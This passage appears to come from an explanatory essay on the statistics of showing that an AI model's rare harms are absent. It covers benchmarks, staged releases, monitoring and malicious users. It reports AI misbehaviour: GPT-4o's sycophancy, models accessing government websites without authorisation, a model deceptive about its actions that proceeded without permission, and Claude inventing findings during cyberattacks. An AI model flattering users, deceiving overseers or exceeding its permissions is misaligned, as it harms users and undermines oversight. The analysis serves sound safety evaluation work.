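The last row is the 3/p formula again. It requires fewer prompts than dividing the odds by 10 because it doesn't account for how often an acceptable model would fail the same test. An acceptable model with a rate of p/2 will often produce a harm too, so a clean run distinguishes the two models less sharply than one might infer from the 5% figure.

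The number of prompts a developer can run limits how low a harm rate a test can certify. Below that limit, even a test that finds no harm can't shift the odds by the required factor. Kaur assumes at most 100,000 prompts and requires only that the odds halve, which puts the limit at about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

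The formula is right, but the limit depends on the budget. A developer who could run ten million independent prompts automatically would lower the limit to about 1 in 7 million. Kaur also notes that the limit applies to whatever the scoring system counts as a harm. A stricter system that flags borderline answers raises p and can make a category detectable again, although the developer then learns about borderline answers.

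Kaur also calculates the likelihood ratio for exactly one harmful answer in n prompts. In these examples, one harmful answer and a clean run change the odds that the model is unsafe by equal factors in opposite directions when p is about 0.69/n. That is about 1 in 750 for 520 prompts and 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts. When p is lower, the harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean run. With 520 prompts and p at 1 in 1,000, one harmful answer multiplies the odds by 1.54, while a clean run multiplies them by 0.77. With the same number of prompts and p at 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds, and a clean run lowers them by about 0.3%.

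Above the crossing rate, a clean result carries more weight than a single failure. At 1 in 100, Kaur finds that it carries 1.4 times the evidence, and uses this to argue that critics have gone too far in dismissing benchmarks. But at that rate an unsafe model would average 5.2 failures in 520 prompts and an acceptable one 2.6, so a single failure is also a sign that the model is acceptable, and the ratio means only that no failures are more reassuring than one. A clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when p is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

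For severe misuse, the developer often most needs to know whether the model can produce a certain output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. If testers get the model to produce it once and can reproduce the result, the model almost certainly can, but testing that finds no failures doesn't show that it can't.

Kaur ties the required likelihood ratio to the loss ratio, L, defined as the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Release is the better choice once the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(L × prior odds). A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. By the same formula, it would take about 92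 million at 1 in 10 million.

The rule makes the assumptions explicit, but the number of prompts it requires depends heavily on the prior. If the regulator started from odds of 1 to 9 instead of even odds, the requirement at a rate of 1 in 100 would fall from 915 prompts to about 480. If the regulator started from odds of 1 to 100, the rule would allow release without any test.

The same ratio applies to red teaming, in which testers actively try to make a model misbehave. In Kaur's example, a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third, even though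 its success rate against an unsafe model is still 90%.

These percentages are illustrative. To measure the first, a developer would have to run the campaign against a model it knows is capable of the harm, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports that rate. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the testers send a hundred prompts, because they choose each prompt based on the last answer.

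### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur then examines what eight existing test suites could establish. Seven have at least 299 prompts, which is enough for common harms: a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would pass a test of that size without a failure less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a model would pass AdvBench without a failure 59.4% of the time and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73.1% of the time. None of the suites has the 2,995 prompts needed to bring this below 5%. The largest, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, gives an upper bound of 1 in 701 on the failure rate if the model makes no mistakes.

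Comparing two models is harder. Kaur simulated tests for a fall in the harm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The power was 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400), 22.6% for AdvBench and 59.3% for SafetyBench. Reaching 80% power takes 3,679 prompts for each model, which agrees with the 18.5/b formula.

The audit is less informative about the individual suites than these figures suggest, because it uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the harm rates. As Kaur acknowledges, the suites also measure different things: XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The calculations assume that prompts are independent, but real suites contain many variations on the same request. The suites also don't resemble ordinary use.

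Kaur acknowledges other limits. The mathematics is elementary and goes back to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper. Published harm rates for leading models are scarce, so the exact power figures are uncertain, although Kaur expects suites to remain adequate at 1 in 100 and inadequate at 1 in 10,000 across the plausible range. The success rates of red-team campaigns are hard to estimate, particularly against acceptable models. The claims about what tests can and can't certify would both need revision if someone found a search method whose required effort grew more slowly than 1/p as harms became rarer.

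Developers could at least report what their tests found. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. It comes from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

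### RotaShield and the trials that followed

Vaccine makers have faced both rare harms and background cases. In August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous condition in which part of the bowel slides into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups. Because vaccinated infants made up most of the trials, at least five of the six cases would occur among them about 39% of the time even if the vaccine had no effect.

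Reports of intussusception then came in from ordinary use. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to suspend vaccination in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. Later estimates put the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the trials would have produced only one extra case on average, and nothing would have distinguished it from the cases that occur anyway.

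The manufacturers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received a placebo. With over 30,000 vaccinated infants, each trial reached the 3/p exposures needed to see a harm with a risk of 1 in 10,000. In the weeks after a dose, the RotaTeq trial had 6 cases among vaccinated infants and 5 in the placebo group, and the Rotarix trial had 6 and 7.

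Those results were good evidence against a risk as large as RotaShield's, but not against a smaller one. After millions of infants had received the new vaccines, health agencies found a small extra risk, roughly between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20,000. Among 34,000 vaccinated infants, that would mean about 0.3 to 1.7 extra cases, too few for either trial to detect. The larger trials could detect smaller risks, but the vaccines still needed to be monitored after release.

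### Flight software

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's critical systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. This rate is too low to verify by running larger tests. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of testing one system, or 340 years of testing a thousand in parallel.

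*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that developers can't avoid the testing needed to show a system is reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, but the developer has to demonstrate that independence. Programmers on separate teams can make the same mistakes, and showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

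Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor begins with almost no information about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another t. The assessor would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to give the system even odds of another billion. An assessor can be more confident only by starting with strong beliefs about the system, and those beliefs also need evidence.

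The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical assistant. Starting from the uniform prior, a clean month with 10,000 users gives a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also be unharmed. The chance that all 1.2 billion users will be unharmed for a month is about 1 in 120,000. The uniform prior is too pessimistic for this to be a forecast, but the result does mean that anyone who is confident the full service will harm no one is relying almost entirely on something other than the clean month.

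*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list on system safety, argues that the lack of proof mattered even though most large airliners turned out to have low accident rates. A regulator certifying a new type has to know whether it is one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse than this, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

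If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles can be enough for those. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not use test drives before release to prove that their cars' death rate was low enough.

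Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo has driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, and at more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. But the calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, so even one death in Waymo's record would leave the comparison inconclusive.

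The evidence is strong for more common outcomes. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58, a difference that chance does not plausibly explain. There were also 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million Waymo miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin, where the sample was small, the institute found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

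Kalra and Paddock's calculation has therefore held up. Waymo accumulated these miles while carrying passengers, not before release, and it still can't make a separate claim about deaths. The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo says splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power, but a serious flaw in the newest version could be hard to see in a total made up mostly of older versions' miles.

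The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to include. California later barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not shown how the cars would behave on freeways.

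## Whether the cohort resembles later users and harm would be noticed

A cohort can be a poor guide to later users, just as Waymo's record on city streets was a poor guide to freeways. After a month without recorded harm among 10,000 users, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 3,333 on the risk per user. That bound applies to the full service only if the users' risks were independent, later users will use the assistant in the same way, and somebody would have noticed any harm. The lack of recorded harm can't show whether these assumptions hold.

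### Clustered exposures

Exposures often come in clusters that share a risk, such as the staff of one company, the conversations of one person or the variations on one test prompt. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average cluster size and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how closely the outcomes within a cluster agree. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the members always come to harm together or not at all. For a rare harm, ρ is roughly the probability that one member comes to harm given that another member has. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent exposures that would estimate the harm rate equally well.

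Kaur gives the example of clusters of 25 with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample is about 0.29n. If the cohort's 10,000 users were 400 company teams of 25, they would provide as much information as about 2,940 independent users, and the bound would rise from 1 in 3,333 to 1 in 980.

Kaur points out that this is an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimated rate, not the probability of seeing no harm. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same m and ρ and a rare harm, a clean result under this model is equivalent to one from about 0.49n independent exposures, which gives a bound of about 1 in 1,650. Both methods show that clustering weakens a clean result, but their estimates of how much differ considerably.

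A developer that has recorded no cases of a harm can't estimate ρ for it and has to use a value from a more common behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Responses written under an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it. A preview without that personality would have measured about a third of the true rate.

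A few heavy users can have a similar effect. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 users account for half of the month's 100,000 conversations. If the harm depends on the user, those 50,000 conversations amount to only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound for users of that kind is 3%. The extreme case is a shared trigger, such as the rare emergency in the earlier example, because all the users on a given day then form a single cluster with ρ close to 1. Each day therefore counts as about one exposure.

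### When later use differs

Even 10,000 fully independent users show only how the model behaves under their own mix of uses. Kaur calls the distribution of test inputs Q and the distribution in deployment P. Finding zero harms in a sample from Q limits the harm rate under Q, but by itself places no limit on the rate under P. Suppose the assistant fails only when users write in one particular language. If nobody in the cohort writes in that language, the month will pass without harm however large the cohort is, but most later users will be at risk if most of them write in it.

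To apply the cohort's bound to the full service, the developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. For example, it could assume that no kind of use is more than w times as common in the full service as it was in the cohort. The later harm rate is then at most w times the cohort's, and the bound becomes 3w/n. With w = 10, the cohort's bound rises to 1 in 333. No finite w is large enough if the full service includes a kind of use that never occurred in the cohort. The developer can check w for features it records, such as language or topic, but not for features it hasn't thought of. The model must also respond to each kind of use as it did in the cohort, and a software update could change its responses.

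Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to test how closely the benchmarks resemble real use. The average similarity in wording was 0.18 among benchmark prompts but only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. For similarity in meaning, as represented by a neural network, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either represents actual use.

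The comparison shows only that these benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks might still resemble real attackers' requests, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to check against. Ordinary queries cover so many subjects that most probably have little in common with each other, which would lower their average similarity to any benchmark. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee a similar harm rate. Kaur used only the first message of each conversation, so the comparison can't show how well the benchmarks represent harms that develop over a long exchange.

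### How early users differ

A cohort of real users avoids the artificial prompts, but early users can differ from later ones. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that, among active users whose names suggested a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in ChatGPT's first few months, compared with 48% by June 2025. Usage also grew faster in low- and middle-income countries in the last year of the study, which probably changed the mix of languages and what other help users had.

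Use also shifted away from work, with the share of non-work messages rising from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in what existing users did rather than to the arrival of new ones. Matching the cohort to later users by age, sex and country therefore isn't enough to make it representative, because the same people may use the model differently a year later.

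An experienced programmer may spot a dangerous command that a beginner would run, so a cohort of skilled users can understate the later harm rate. A cohort can also overstate it, because early users may be more adventurous and find failures that ordinary users never encounter. A vetted cohort will usually understate the rate of misuse.

A cohort can leave out vulnerable groups altogether. Chatterji and colleagues excluded messages from users who gave their age as under 18, as well as deleted conversations and banned accounts, so even their sample of about a million messages doesn't show how teenagers use ChatGPT. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's product for teenagers and found failures in five key areas. A month without observed harm among adults would be little evidence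 against such failures.

Short trials also overrepresent frequent users. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) imagine a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day trial reaches about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors. Under their model, doubling the length of the trial only halves the bias. Someone who opens the assistant on one day in 100 has only a 26% chance of appearing in a 30-day trial.

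Wang and colleagues correct for this by comparing the result of the full trial with the results when each day is left out in turn. In simulated 14-day trials with a true effect of 0.333, the correction reduced the average error from 0.022 to about −0.002. When they added a novelty effect, which their model doesn't allow for, the correction reduced the error only from 0.037 to 0.013. The method can't improve the estimate from a release with no observed harms, because the estimated harm rate is zero whichever day the developer leaves out.

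### Harms that nobody records

The rule of three also assumes that monitoring catches every harm. If it catches each harm with probability s, each user produces a recorded harm with probability sp. The chance of recording no harm in a month is then (1 − sp)^n, and the 95% upper bound on the harm rate becomes 3/(ns).

| Monitoring sensitivity (s) | 95% bound for 10,000 users | People harmed among 1.2 billion at that rate |
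|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3,333 | 360,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,667 | 720,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 333 | 3.6 million |
| 1% | 1 in 33 | 36 million |

At a sensitivity of 10%, the 10,000 users are worth only 1,000 perfectly monitored ones.

Sensitivity should count only harms noticed before the developer decides whether to widen access, since harms noticed later can't inform that decision. In June 2026, OpenAI models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI didn't notify Australia until September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). This was not a staged release, but with a similar delay, a developer that relied on outside victims to report harm could have gone through two monthly stages before hearing of it.

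A developer can estimate s by planting known harmful conversations in the traffic and counting how many its monitoring finds. This estimate is probably too high for real harms, because testers plant cases they already know how to recognise. It also covers only what appears in a conversation, not injuries that happen later.

### False alarms

False alarms from automatic detectors could already hide a doubling in cases of psychosis or mania, and they are a bigger problem for rarer harms. If a harm occurs in one conversation per million, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate produces 0.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones per million conversations, so about one alarm in 1,100 is true.

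The cohort's 100,000 conversations would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.09 true ones. Reviewers could read all 100. If they read only 20, chosen at random, overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to 18%, because a real case would probably be among the 80 unread alarms. At ten conversations per user, the full service would produce about 12 million alarms a month, 10,800 of them true.

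For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9 in a million. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes about 3.3 million harmless conversations with no false alarms. A developer could instead pass every alarm to a second detector with the same accuracy. If the two made independent mistakes, about 45% of the remaining alarms would be true, though sensitivity would fall to 81%. But a violent short story that sets off one detector may well set off the other. A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms, but it lowers s, so a clean month gives a weaker bound.

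### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

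Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

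The offline results were generally good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. None of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. However, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, says that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

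Forced to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

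A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The trial then judged the model partly by the same ratings. If people like flattery, a sycophantic model scores well on this measure, and ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result. The trial had enough exposures to reveal the excessive agreement, which was common, but its monitoring sensitivity for this problem was close to zero.

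An early sign came in March, before the update, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored in April dated from March and also had sycophancy problems. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the *Times* as finding that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening".

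How much severe harm resulted is uncertain. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. These links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, and some cases also involved other models. The links concern GPT-4o in general, whereas the April update was in use for only a few days.

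### Later cases

Anthropic had a similar failure in 2026, though the result was worse software rather than severe harm. Between 4 March and 16 April it made three changes to its programming tool Claude Code and related products, and users complained that the model had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

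One change contained a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested external builds. Another change limited the number of words in the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing found no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public build, which would make them a more representative cohort.

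OpenAI's testing also failed to catch its models' habit of mentioning goblins. The company first saw the pattern clearly after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI then measured a 175% rise in the use of "goblin", but didn't consider the level alarming. It found the link to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4, when the habit had become more obvious. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees, who by then knew what to look for, noticed the goblins while testing that model, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

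In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. This time the company had tests for the behaviour and acted on the result, in line with its promise after the GPT-4o episode to let behavioural problems block a release. The decision doesn't show how well the same tests would find a problem that nobody had identified beforehand.

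### What better cohorts and monitoring can repair

A developer can improve representativeness with a stratified cohort, which recruits a chosen number of users from each important group. If a group will make up 1% of later users, a random cohort of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them, and a month with no observed harm would give an upper bound of 3% on the group's rate of harm. Recruiting 2,000 of the 10,000 from that group lowers its bound to 0.15%. The bound for everyone else rises only from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 2,667, which is worth accepting if the group is especially vulnerable.

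Users in the "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode may be less representative, because they choose to join and want to give feedback. They may report more problems, which raises s, but they are unlikely to resemble people who would never volunteer. A developer can also make its tests more like ordinary use by replaying real conversations through a new model.

Active follow-up means contacting users instead of waiting for complaints. If 60% of the cohort answers a survey that detects 80% of the harms among respondents, s is 0.48 and the bound for 10,000 users is 1 in 1,600, compared with 1 in 333 at a sensitivity of 10%. The calculation assumes that harmed users are as likely to answer as anyone else. Those who have died or are in hospital won't answer, so for the worst harms the developer also needs information from relatives, doctors or public records.

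Better outcome measures address the failure in the GPT-4o trial most directly. OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and has since consulted mental-health professionals to design tests of whether a model recognises urgency and directs people to human help. In extended simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the simulated users may differ from real ones. The percentages also count responses rather than whole conversations. If failures were independent, a conversation with 50 responses would have a 39% chance of containing at least one failure.

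With the corrections combined, the bound is about 3wD/(ns), where D is the factor by which clustering reduces the effective sample. With invented values of D = 2, w = 3 and s = 0.5, a month with no observed harm among 10,000 users gives a bound of 1 in 278. A stratified cohort that lowers w to 1.5 and follow-up that raises s to 0.8 would improve the bound to 1 in 889. Even with those improvements, the developer would need 37,500 users to match the original 1 in 3,333. If nobody has thought to measure a harm, s may be close to zero, and no realistic number of extra users would make up for that.

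## Why one malicious user in a small cohort can be enough

A developer who recruits a more representative cohort and follows it more closely will learn more about accidents. These steps help much less with deliberate misuse, where a single user can do serious damage.

### The argument and its limits

The attack on a hospital's network in the earlier example would mostly harm people outside the cohort. The damage depends on the target and on what the attacker can do with the model, so it would be the same whether the assistant had 1,000 users or a billion. One capable person might be enough to carry it out. If all of this is true, a smaller cohort makes an attack less likely but not less harmful.

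A trial that gives a lethal new drug to 100 patients can kill at most 100 people, leaving aside unusual products such as live vaccines that can spread. Researchers can therefore start with a few patients and know the worst possible outcome. Giving an AI model to 100 people does not limit the number who could be harmed to 100.

A limited release can still reduce the risk from malicious users. A short stage gives an attacker less time, and a developer that notices an attack can cut off access before it spreads. Some kinds of misuse need many participants, and a small cohort is less likely to include a malicious user. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, the full service, with 1.2 billion users, has about 12,000 malicious ones, while a cohort of 10,000 probably has none.

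### The malicious-user formula

With the malicious-user share, q, in place of the harm rate, the earlier formula gives the chance that a cohort of n contains at least one person both willing and able to cause severe harm:

1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nq).

Not every attempt succeeds, so let c be the probability that a malicious user causes severe harm during the stage. Then p = qc, the expected number of successful attackers is nqc, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−nqc). The table uses an invented q of 1 in 100,000.

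| Cohort (n) | Expected malicious users (nq) | Chance of at least one | Chance that at least one succeeds, if c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | 63% |

A 1% chance of a successful attack may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a stolen customer list, but not if it is a long power cut. To compare these risks, the developer can calculate the expected damage of each by multiplying nqc by the average damage per successful attacker. Shrinking the cohort lowers the expected damage only by reducing n.

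Nobody has a good estimate of q. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but these are only the accounts it caught. One person can open several accounts, and the analysis covers low-risk as well as high-risk actors.

q also depends on the model, because a more capable model makes more people able to cause harm. Suppose one user in 1,000 is willing to attack a hospital, and one in 100 of those could do it with the current assistant. Then q is 1 in 100,000. If a new version makes one in ten of them able, q rises to 1 in 10,000. The chance that a cohort of 10,000 contains at least one user both willing and able then rises from 9.5% to 63%, even though the share of willing users is the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such an increase in capability in GPT-6 Astra, which reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.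 This means that with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

### How admission changes the share

Vetting should lower q, but people also choose whether to apply. A model that helps with break-ins is more attractive to criminals than a general assistant. Suppose malicious people are r times as likely to apply as everyone else, and that they pass the screening with probability x while legitimate applicants pass with probability y. The share in the cohort is then about

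q × r × x / y.

If r is 20 and the screening admits 10% of malicious applicants and 80% of legitimate ones, the share of malicious users in the cohort is 2.5 times q. A cohort of 10,000 then has a 22% chance of containing at least one, compared with 9.5% for 10,000 people drawn at random from the general population. The screening would have to stop 96% of malicious applicants to cancel out the self-selection.

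Stolen access can add malicious people to the cohort who never applied. If h is the chance that a malicious outsider gets hold of a given user's access during the stage, the effective share of malicious users rises from q to about q + h. Suppose vetting has lowered q to 1 in a million but h is 1 in 10,000. A cohort of 10,000 then has a 64% chance of giving a malicious person access. Perfect vetting would only lower this to 63%, so the developer should focus on account security instead.

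Counting accounts can also understate n. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to extend its vetted cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). For example, 300 teams of 20 members would add 6,000 people, any of whom could misuse the model or lose a password.

### What a quiet preview says about misuse

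A month without recorded misuse is weak evidence of safety. If 1 in 100,000 users is an attacker, a cohort of 10,000 would probably contain none, even if attackers were as likely as other users to be in it. In practice they are less likely to be, and those who are may refrain from misuse.

Suppose vetting removes 90% of the malicious users, which lowers the expected number in the cohort from 0.1 to 0.01. If four in five of the rest wait for the general release, an expected 0.002 act during the preview. If half of those succeed and monitoring catches half of the successes, the expected number of recorded attacks is 0.0005. The developer would then have a 99.95% chance of recording no attacks that month. If the success rate c stayed at one half, the 12,000 malicious users of the full service would include 6,000 successful attackers.

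Whether an attacker benefits from waiting for a wider release depends on the developer's plans. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that some trusted cyber defenders would get access that week and that wider availability would follow soon, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*. An attacker who read this could avoid the vetting by waiting, though by then Google might have improved its safeguards and defenders might have fixed the flaws most useful to the attacker. If a developer intends to keep a model restricted, waiting won't help, so the attacker would have to deceive the screeners or steal access.

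### Recorded cases of misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-documented example of damage by a single operator. A cybercriminal, labelled GTG-2002, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. In one month the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, sort the stolen data, decide how much to demand and write the ransom notes. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity.

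The case supports the argument about third parties. One Anthropic customer harmed many organisations, and also harmed patients and staff by stealing their records. But without knowing what the criminal could have done unaided, nobody can say how many of the 17 intrusions Claude made possible.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a larger operation. According to the report, a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" and estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating,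 banning accounts as it found them.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own systems, and didn't explain why it attributed the group to the Chinese state. It gave no data that would let outsiders check the 80–90% estimate. Its claim that the attack ran largely without human intervention needs qualifying, since people approved the move to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic, which sells AI for cyber defence, also used the report to recommend that security teams adopt it.

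Even if every detail is right, GTG-1002 is weaker evidence than GTG-2002 that one user is enough, because Anthropic describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated group. More recent cases suggest that such resources matter less than they did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the security news site CyberScoop, they included an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (ways to take advantage of security flaws). The radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic also said lone individuals could now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

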